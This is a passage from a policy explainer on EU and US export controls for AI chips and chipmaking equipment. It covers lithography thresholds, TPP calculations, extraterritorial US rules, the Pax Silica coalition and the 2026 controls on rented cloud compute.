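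The EU route also relies on broad agreement. The Commission based its first update on commitments that all member states had accepted, so a single government could probably have held it up. But the EU has 27 members, compared with the regime's 42, and Russia is not one of them.

Many of the new entries closely follow the American ones, even in their numbering. Technology for gate-all-around transistors is 3E905 on the US list and 3E505 on the EU list, and quantum computers are 4A906 and 4A506. The Commission also added AI chips to its 500 series, as 3A501.a.16, although the United States keeps them outside its 900 series.

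EU sanctions ban exports to Russia of anything on the common dual-use list, with some exceptions, so each new 500 series entry automatically falls under the ban, as National Law Review notes. Russia can therefore no longer keep an item out of this part of the EU's sanctions by blocking it in Wassenaar.

### How one constant brings in a lithography machine

For the EU, the entries on chipmaking machines probably matter more than the one on AI chips, because ASML is Dutch and Europe makes few AI processors. One entry, 3B501.f, covers some of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines that the Netherlands had controlled on its own since 2023. DUV machines are a generation older than EUV machines, but factories can use the best of them to make advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes.

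The older entry, which follows the Wassenaar list, covers DUV machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. It estimates the smallest feature with this formula:

smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the machine's light, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light its lens can gather. K is a constant that stands for how much engineers can get out of the process. The older entry sets K at 0.35. ASML's most capable DUV machines, which print through a film of water, use light of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35:

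193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

By this calculation the machines miss the 45-nanometre limit and need no licence under the older entry. The new entry keeps the limit but lowers K to 0.25:

193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

The same machines now fall within the limit, but the new entry adds a second test and covers only those that can align one printed layer with the next to within 1.50 nanometres. Less precise DUV machines therefore remain outside the common EU list, even if the Netherlands or the United States controls them separately.

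The 2025 list also covers some etching and deposition machines, and thin protective films for EUV masks. The 2026 update added tools for inspecting EUV masks, tools for coating and developing the light-sensitive layer in EUV printing, and two types of machine for cleaning individual wafers. EUV accessories are of little immediate use to a Chinese factory without EUV machines, but they might be useful to a Chinese company trying to build one.

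### Where the EU and American chip thresholds differ

The EU measures AI chips with the same formula as the United States but sets different thresholds. Since November 2025 it has controlled any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. Since 20 November 2026 it has also controlled chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 if they are designed for data centres and have a performance density of at least 5.92. Computers and circuit boards that contain controlled chips also need a licence.

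The Commission evidently worked from the American text. A technical note to the 2025 entry gives two examples of chips that reach a TPP of 6,000. The first performs 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which is correct. The second performs 300 trillion at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of only 4,800, the American threshold, when the figure should have been 375 trillion.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a performance density of 5.0 needs no licence under the EU entry, because it falls below the upper TPP threshold of 6,000 and is not dense enough for the lower band. In the United States, the same chip falls into the stricter tier of 3A090, where a TPP of 4,800 is enough at any density.

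| Chip | TPP | Performance density | EU list from Nov 2025 | EU list from Nov 2026 | Stricter US tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | about 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Nvidia A100 | about 4,990 | about 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Example chip | 5,000 | 5.0 | Not controlled | Not controlled | Controlled |

The remaining gap is narrow. The example chip would need 1,000 square millimetres of logic silicon (5,000 ÷ 5.0). A lithography machine cannot print that much in one exposure, so the maker would have to join at least two dies. Any chip with a TPP of 5,000 needs about 845 square millimetres to get below the density limit. Few designers would choose such a large chip for so little performance unless they wanted to avoid the control or could use only an older production process.

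The gap in the first year was more serious. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was one of the main chips the United States set out to keep from China in October 2022. Its TPP is just under 5,000, so the EU entry did not cover it until November 2026. It is covered now because its density is above the limit, though only slightly. The EU entry still leaves out the chips in the second, weaker American tier, as well as gaming and workstation chips with a TPP below 6,000, whatever their density.

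In practice, the EU chip entry mostly affects resale. The dual-use regulation covers goods that leave the EU or pass through it, as well as sales that an EU-based broker arranges between non-EU countries. A German data centre that wants to sell its used H100s to a buyer in Dubai now needs a European licence. It may need an American one too if the chips fall under American re-export rules, which can also cover chips that the EU controls miss.

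### A shared list without shared licensing decisions

In the EU, the Commission updates the control list, but national authorities decide on licences. If a Dutch and a German company each apply to sell China etching machines covered by the same entry, the two governments can reach different decisions.

Listing an item also does not ban its export to China. China was the largest destination for authorised EU dual-use exports, with 25% of their value, according to the European Commission's annual report (2026). Member states refused 487 transactions on security grounds. These figures cover all dual-use items, including industrial machines and chemicals, so they show only that European licensing for China as a whole is much more permissive than the American presumption of denial for the most advanced chips, not how governments treat AI chips.

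The United States rewards matching controls through License Exception IEC. To qualify, a country must control the item with equivalent technical parameters, but BIS does not make eligibility conditional on how the country treats applications for China. A government could therefore copy the American text, approve every sale to China and still satisfy the published test. It might face diplomatic pressure, but not through the exception.

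The EU also allows licence-free trade with some countries. Its standing authorisation, EU001, covers eligible exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (with Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU names these countries in advance, whereas BIS checks each country's controls item by item. EU001 therefore gives a partner less reason to add a particular item to its own list than the BIS approach does.

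### What allied governments can and cannot do in law

Allied law generally lets governments list new items, as the Dutch and Japanese measures showed, but gives them fewer ways to restrict unlisted ones. Suppose Huawei orders a pump that is on no control list. An American supplier may need a licence because Huawei is on the Entity List. A German supplier faces no such requirement, because neither Germany nor the EU has an equivalent list. According to CSIS, EU governments have to use sanctions law to restrict exports to a named company. Sanctions are a more serious political step, and EU member states normally have to adopt them unanimously.

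German authorities could still block the pump's export because of its intended use, but allied end-use controls generally cover only weapons of mass destruction and some military purposes. CSIS identified the EU as a possible exception, but found no ally with a counterpart to the American rule on items for advanced chip factories. If Huawei wanted the pump for a factory that makes commercial AI chips, the German authorities would have to show a link to weapons or the armed forces.

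The EU's end-use controls on unlisted items also vary between member states. In every member state, an exporter that knows of a prohibited use must notify the authorities. Article 4(3) of the dual-use regulation lets each state also require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. According to a table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), 15 member states had adopted this stricter rule in full and Belgium had done so in part. The other 11 had not, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, which has some of Europe's most important controls on listed chipmaking equipment.

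Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named end users, but their powers are narrower than the American ones. Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. When CSIS compared these systems in early 2025, no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies in the way the United States had. Taiwan moved closer to the American approach in June 2025, when it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list.

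Allied controls differ most from American ones in how they treat activity abroad. No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and most have no counterpart to the US restrictions on what American citizens may do for foreign chip factories. If a Dutch engineer helps a Chinese factory with equipment that no list covers, the Dutch government has much less legal power to intervene than the US government would have if the engineer were a US citizen.

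China's export control law now resembles the American system more closely than most allied laws do. By CSIS's count, China has passed at least five economic security laws since 2020, and in October 2024 it issued a regulation that provides for an equivalent of the Entity List. China can also control unlisted items whose use might endanger its "national security or national interests", which is a much broader test than the allies' weapons-focused ones.

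CSIS nevertheless concluded that weak legal powers only partly explain why allied controls lag behind American ones, because governments also need enough staff to enforce controls and the will to impose them. The events of 2023 support this conclusion, since the Netherlands and Japan both found a power they could use in existing law within months of the reported deal, one of them in an act more than 70 years old. An ally that says it cannot add a chipmaking machine to its control list is therefore probably unwilling to do so, though it may really lack the legal power to blacklist Huawei.

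### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. It brings together many of the governments whose cooperation the chip controls require, but it includes no export controls.

The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the first Pax Silica summit but did not sign its declaration (KBS World, *Pax Silica*). Both were members by June 2026, as was the EU (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). After that month's summit, Bean put the membership at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan (*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). He noted that critics find the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, though his own view was more favourable.

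The founding declaration comes closest to export controls in a sentence on enforcement, which exists in two versions. In the text published in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, signatories recognise the importance of "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies from "countries or entities of concern". The version on a Lithuanian government website has "cooperation on" instead of "coordinating" and omits the reference to countries or entities of concern. Both versions refer to "our respective policies", so each government keeps whatever controls it already has.

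Ten participants went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They were the United States and the United Kingdom, five countries in the Indo-Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia) and three in the Middle East (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates). They called the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chain cooperation, security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. (The declaration uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.)

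The declaration lists no items, sets no performance threshold and does not oblige its signatories to require or refuse licences. It also does not name China. The Netherlands, the EU and Taiwan did not sign it, so it does not include the governments that oversee ASML and TSMC.

Its definition of sensitive technologies may be its most useful part for future controls. The definition includes technologies that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage", along with the means of producing them. Wassenaar's criteria concern military capabilities, so a list based on economic leverage could cover much more of the chip supply chain. A working group could in principle draft such a list, but each government would still need to put it into national law, and EU governments would have to fit it within the grounds that Article 9 allows.

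Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, who leads the initiative, has emphasised trade more than restriction. In June 2026 he said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". He also announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up members' shipments of AI goods through Panama, with pre-approval and checks on cargo. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the coalition as more transactional than the earlier policy of coordinating controls with the Netherlands and Japan, and less concerned with blocking access to advanced AI. A member could license the sale of a chipmaking machine to China without breaching any specific obligation in either declaration.

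## How does the United States apply its own controls beyond its borders?

The United States treats some goods made abroad as subject to its own export law, so a company in one foreign country may need a US licence to sell to a customer in another. It claims this authority when American technology went into making the product, when the product contains American parts, or when an American helps with the sale. Whether the sale needs a licence often depends on the buyer and its owners. Since 2022 BIS has used these powers to keep chips, memory and chipmaking machines from China without waiting for other governments, though it has relaxed some of the restrictions since 2025.

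### One chip, from Britain to Malaysia

Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the US foreign direct product rule covers goods that never enter the United States, if they are the product of American technology, software or equipment. For example, a British company might design an AI chip for data centres with a total processing performance (TPP) of 10,000, have TSMC make it in Taiwan, and sell it to a Malaysian cloud company. The chip can fall under US law through this rule even though no American company takes part and it has no American parts.

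The chip's TPP of 10,000 is far above the 4,800 threshold in entry 3A090, so it is the kind of item the rule covers. The seller then checks how the chip was made. The rule applies if the chip is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a "major component" that is such a product. TSMC uses machines based on American technology, and these count even if the toolmaker built them outside the United States. The version of the rule for AI chips now covers every country, so the destination matters less than it used to.

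The British chip is therefore subject to US export law, but that alone does not mean the sale needs a licence. Sales to Malaysia have needed one only since 19 November 2026. The chip also remains subject to US law after delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this is true even when the chip is inside a foreign-made server, so the Malaysian company would need a further licence to sell that server to China.

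The rule is powerful because American tools are hard to replace. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was "extremely challenging" to make chips above the thresholds without American technology, software and tools.

### Parts, people and owners

The de minimis rule is based on what a product contains rather than how a company made it. A foreign product ordinarily comes under US law if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. A South Korean machine worth $4 million could contain up to $1 million of controlled American parts and still go to China without falling under this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) cut the threshold to zero for some chipmaking machines, so a single listed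 American chip in such a machine's electronics can now bring it under US law.

The Entity List can also extend US controls to foreign-made goods. BIS attaches footnotes to some companies' entries, and certain footnotes have their own foreign direct product rule. In October 2023, BIS added 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips to the list under footnote 4. Footnote 5, created in December 2024, marks organisations that BIS links to the production of advanced chips. A foreign toolmaker may need a licence if one of these organisations has any part in the deal, whether as buyer, intermediary or user, regardless of where the goods are delivered.

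The US persons rule applies anywhere in the world, even when the product has no American link, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) notes. In October 2023 BIS specified that the rule covers Americans who authorise or deliver a shipment as well as those who service machines. If an American runs a Malaysian trading company that sells a wholly Malaysian machine to an advanced chip factory in China, the machine needs no US licence, but the American needs one to approve the shipment.

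The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls chip exports according to who owns the buyer. Since October 2023 it has required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the company operates in an allied country. BIS explained that Chinese companies might otherwise set up data centres abroad and continue to train their AI models there. The rule gives sellers more to check, since a buyer's ultimate parent may own it through several holding companies and be harder to confirm than a delivery address.

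### Four rounds of gaps and responses

The October 2022 rule covered chips that had both a processing performance of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. The formula for processing performance was much the same as the one for today's TPP. BIS included connection speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

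Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections. Nvidia also reduced the chips' processing performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*. Tom's Hardware later reported that by late 2023, Chinese buyers were training AI models on the H800 without significant problems.

In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test and added performance density, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, now needed a licence for export to China. BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to about 40 countries, because it had seen Chinese buyers obtain chips through third countries.

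Nvidia then cut down the H100 again to make the H20. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, gives the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives 296 trillion, which is the speed at 8 bits. Both figures lead to the same result:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

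The H20 uses the H100's die of about 814 square millimetres:

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

A data-centre chip needed a licence for China if it met any row of this table:

| Tier of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Why the H20 escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | At least 4,800 | Any | TPP too low |
| Stricter | At least 1,600 | At least 5.92 | Density too low |
| Second | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP 32 points too low |
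| Second | At least 1,600 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density too low |

The H20 was 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. If it had performed 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second instead of 296, it would have fallen into the second tier. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's peak processing performance, which is a serious handicap for training. Yet SemiAnalysis reported that it was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference, or running a trained language model. A chip has to read much of the model from memory to produce each word, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100, and the 2023 thresholds did not take memory into account.

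In December 2024, BIS controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory to restrict Chinese companies that designed their own AI chips but still depended on imported memory. The rule covered memory stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every stack in production at the time. Because the test divides speed by area, a chip designer cannot avoid it by using more, smaller stacks. The rule did not affect the H20, because memory already packaged with a processor falls under the controls on the processor.

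The same rule dealt with chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found that Chinese factories of concern were still buying machines made outside the United States with American technology or with chips that depended on it, so it created two new foreign direct product rules. One covers a limited set of advanced machines for any buyer in China. The other covers a much wider range, but only for organisations marked with footnote 5. Both apply even if a machine's only American link is that it contains a chip made in a factory that uses American tools. BIS told sellers to presume such a link for the footnote 5 rule whenever a machine contains a chip.

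Mondaq interprets these rules as covering virtually every chipmaking machine in the world, but BIS exempted most sales from a list of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. It reasoned that the listed governments belonged to the multilateral regimes and had the power to control the machines themselves. It also exempted exports of the advanced machines from any other country with equivalent controls, so a government could free its toolmakers from the American licence requirement by imposing its own.

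The next gap was at the foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. A foundry often cannot tell whether a customer's chip will cross the performance thresholds, and some contracts could prevent it from examining the design. In 2023 BIS told foundries to investigate orders for chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to package it into a more powerful product.

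In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip (roughly, one at 16 nanometres or below) is an AI chip in the stricter tier. They can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer. The initial list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Nokia. A designer from Taiwan or certain allied countries can also count as "authorised" if it gives the foundry information about itself to pass on to BIS. For other designers, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS preferred measures such as transistor count because companies in the supply chain can verify them, whereas they may have to take a customer's word for peak performance.

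### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the same week of January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to regulate the global spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. It would have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions and limits that depended on which of three tiers the country was in.

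The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could have bought chips for use in those countries largely without limits. The bottom tier was Country Group D:5 and Macau, for which BIS would presumptively deny licences. Most of the world was in between, including India, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 EU member states. For each country in this middle tier, BIS set a general cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. In H100s, with a TPP of about 15,800 each, that comes to:

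790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Each buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without it counting towards the cap. Data-centre operators could get higher limits if they met security conditions. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025 and with the rest from 15 January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the first date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Companies and partner governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. Its caps would have limited American sales even in friendly countries and divided the EU's single market.

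The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In August 2026 CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still included the instruction to calculate TPP separately for countries with an allocation. Companies could not be sure which related provisions still applied. John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China urged BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in force. He said the announcement had made it unclear whether foundries such as TSMC could still export unpackaged chips to companies without approval.

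The administration had promised a replacement, but it withdrew its March 2026 draft of a new global licensing scheme. BIS did not remove the country tiers, the caps and the control on model weights until November 2026. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so it can require licences for another country without first extending its authority to foreign-made chips sent there.

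### Sales to China for a share of the revenue

Policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, this time because of the chip's memory and connection speeds. In July it said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government.

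Officials argued that sales of older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Critics in both parties replied that the chips would strengthen Chinese AI, including its military uses. They also objected to the payments, arguing that a share of the revenue does not make a dangerous chip safer and that there is little reason to require a licence for a chip that poses no threat to national security. Some lawyers doubted that the payments were legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute bars fees for licence applications.

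BIS put the H200 policy into regulation with its move to case-by-case review in January 2026. Besides the TPP limit of 21,000, the rule requires a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names along with the H200, performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

TPP = 2,615 × 8 ≈ 20,900

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 thresholds, but this time BIS appears to have chosen a threshold to fit chips already on the market.

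The new policy covers only exports from the United States. H200s shipped directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the processors, still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where a laboratory must test them and the government can collect its 25% through an import tariff that Trump imposed the same month. Chinese buyers must screen the chips' remote users, and applicants must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year.

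In late November 2026, BIS's policy was still to review licence applications for weaker chips case by case, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Exporters still need a licence to sell the H20 or H200 to China, but BIS no longer presumes it will deny one. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the limit for case-by-case review, so BIS presumes denial.

### Chinese-owned companies abroad

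When BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China, so a Chinese cloud company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Frankfurt. A&O Shearman's November summary describes a wider policy, under which companies headquartered in China also get case-by-case review.

BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned companies abroad in May 2026 and returned to the subject in the preamble to its November rule. Under the headquarters rule, exporters need a licence for chips destined "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now maintains that this wording has always covered chips that others receive on a Chinese company's behalf, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, although an exporter could read it as covering only chips that the company itself receives. BIS's reading includes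 chips that the Chinese company paid for, directly or indirectly, and chips in a data centre where it remotely uses more than half of the compute.

BIS advised companies to report themselves if they had violated the requirement under this interpretation. Because BIS presented the interpretation as a clarification, it also exposes past deals to penalties, whereas a new requirement would have applied only to later transactions. Morrison Foerster considers such claims about past data-centre deals "contestable". The rule that contained the clarification also added a separate control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, which suggests that the older wording did not cover every such case.

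### Five countries and a tighter foundry rule

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the movement of chips to users or places that a licence does not allow. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

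BIS decides on these applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS applies a presumption of approval for countries such as Jordan, which have needed licences since 2023 but are not under an arms embargo. On paper, Malaysian buyers, whose applications get case-by-case review, now face a less favourable standard than Jordanian ones.

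An exporter needs no licence under the five-country requirement if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but it has to send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, product, quantity, TPP and date. Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia without a new licence, while a local competitor would have to apply for one to get the same chips. The exemption fits BIS's concern about diversion if American companies are easier to supervise, but it also gives them a commercial advantage in all five countries.

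BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Those countries could face consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system, so the threats put pressure on whole economies as well as individual companies.

The foundry rule became stricter too. For designers from the five countries or from Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, foundries and packaging companies can no longer overcome the presumption by attesting to a low transistor count. The designer generally needs BIS's approval or must qualify as authorised. Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs an advanced phone chip with 10 billion transistors. Before November 2026, TSMC could have made and packaged the chip and attested that it was below the limit. Now the start-up needs BIS's approval, because designers based in Malaysia cannot qualify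 as authorised. Without that approval, TSMC has to treat the phone chip as an AI processor and get a licence.

Chinese designers cannot apply for approval, so the change gives BIS a say over advanced chips that foreign foundries make for them, even chips with no use in AI data centres. Some friendly countries also face disruption. Holland & Knight points out that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so a new worldwide licence requirement affects their AI chips at once unless BIS has already approved them. Designers in Taiwan and the eligible allied countries have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after BIS extended an April deadline, according to PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies* (2026). Those that apply can remain authorised for another 180 days while BIS considers the application.

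### Quick to impose, quick to reverse

The main advantage of acting alone is speed. BIS released the November 2026 rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. US law exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before it issues such rules. Neither the EU nor Wassenaar can act nearly as fast. When Nvidia exposed the weakness of the 2022 thresholds with the A800 and H800, BIS replaced the thresholds within about a year, but by then Chinese buyers had acquired many of the chips.

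American controls reach widely, but their reach depends on foreign companies continuing to need American technology. In 2023 many companies warned BIS that its rules might lead manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. That is difficult in the short term, because a toolmaker that replaces an American chip with a Taiwanese one gains little if the Taiwanese factory also uses American machines. Over time, though, a rule triggered by a single chip gives companies a stronger reason to look for suppliers with no American link than the 25% threshold did, because the threshold let them keep most of their American parts.

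BIS can also loosen a control as quickly as it imposes one. In April 2025 the government stopped unlicensed sales of the H20 to China. Nine months later BIS opened the way for sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance, again without prior public comment. The government also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have affected nearly every country, with an announcement before most exporters had to comply. Some flexibility is useful because chip thresholds become outdated quickly and BIS sometimes has to correct mistakes. But a foreign toolmaker or government that gives up Chinese sales to match an American rule has no assurance that the rule will last.

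A multilateral control would be harder to undo. Because Wassenaar works by consensus, any member can block the removal of an item from the common list as well as the addition of one. If the group had listed AI chips in 2022, the United States could still have approved more licences for China, but it could not have removed the chips from the list by itself.

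## Can a government control computing power that is rented instead of shipped?

Export law deals with goods, software and technology that move, and a customer who rents chips over a network receives none of these. For years Chinese companies could therefore use advanced AI chips abroad that they could not legally buy. In November 2026 BIS closed much of this gap by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Some lawyers doubt that US law authorises BIS to impose this requirement, and no ally is known to have a matching control.

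### Why renting was not exporting

BIS set out its position on cloud computing in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a company providing computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS similarly allowed foreign customers to run a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

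Suppose a Chinese company wanted to use 5,000 H100s in 2024. It would have needed a licence to buy them for use in Shanghai or, under the headquarters rule of October 2023, for its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian operator could buy the chips without a licence and rent them out. The Chinese company could then upload its data and code, train a model and download the result, while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

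The headquarters rule did not expressly cover computing power delivered as a service, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it also said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited China's access to such services. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. Smugglers probably moved some of those chips to China, but Chinese companies had less reason to pay smugglers while renting computing power seemed legal.

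Chinese companies began renting computing power early on. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the AI company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. By February 2026, remote access had become "a path of least resistance" around shipment controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

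Rentals have one advantage over sales for a government that wants to limit China's compute. An operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can recall a chip once it is in Shanghai. This helps only if the operator knows who the customer is and has a reason to act.

### A control on the chips behind the service

BIS restricted rented compute by controlling exports of the hardware, without declaring the rental itself an export. Under a new section of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of compute to companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP figures. Compute provided to companies based elsewhere also counts if their ultimate parent is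 in one of those places.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid liability by choosing not to find out for certain. The control applies to data centres in every foreign country, including close allies. WilmerHale notes that, unlike the five-country requirement, it has no exemption for American operators.

The control still applies after delivery. Suppose a Thai operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers, and in 2027 a Chinese company asks to rent 1,000 of them. The chips would not move or change owner, but BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator would need a licence. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export. For shipments made without a licence since 19 November 2026, the seller must tell the recipient about this requirement, according to National Law Review.

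Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027. Applying by then is not enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS processes applications. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that must keep buying new chips to stay competitive. This threat may also work better than a fine, which an operator with no assets in the United States could ignore.

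BIS will review applications for rentals case by case, but it presumes denial for exports of Nvidia's B200 to China. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting the chip in Thailand than of importing it. BIS has not published criteria that would show how much the outcomes will differ.

### The threshold in chips

With a TPP of about 15,800 for each H100, the threshold comes to:

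12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

National Law Review made the same calculation for several products, with slightly more precise figures:

| Product | Approximate TPP | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A data centre can thus reach the threshold with four racks of B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed each buyer more than twice as much per year, but it applied to purchases. The new threshold applies only to the share of a data centre's compute that Chinese and other covered companies use, so a Malaysian operator can still own 100,000 chips without reaching it.

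Companies with leading models mostly do not say how many chips they used to train them, so the best-documented comparisons date from 2024. Meta reported training its largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,000 H100s, about 21 times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, the H100 variant with slower connections, for its V3 model. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, not counting earlier experiments. On 760 chips of the same speed, it would have taken:

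2,788,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours, or about five months

A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the threshold and still train a model like V3, though it would need five months instead of two. It would struggle to train a leading model of late 2026 this way, since developers have moved to much larger clusters. It could also use the same chips to run smaller experiments, adapt existing models, or run a finished model for customers.

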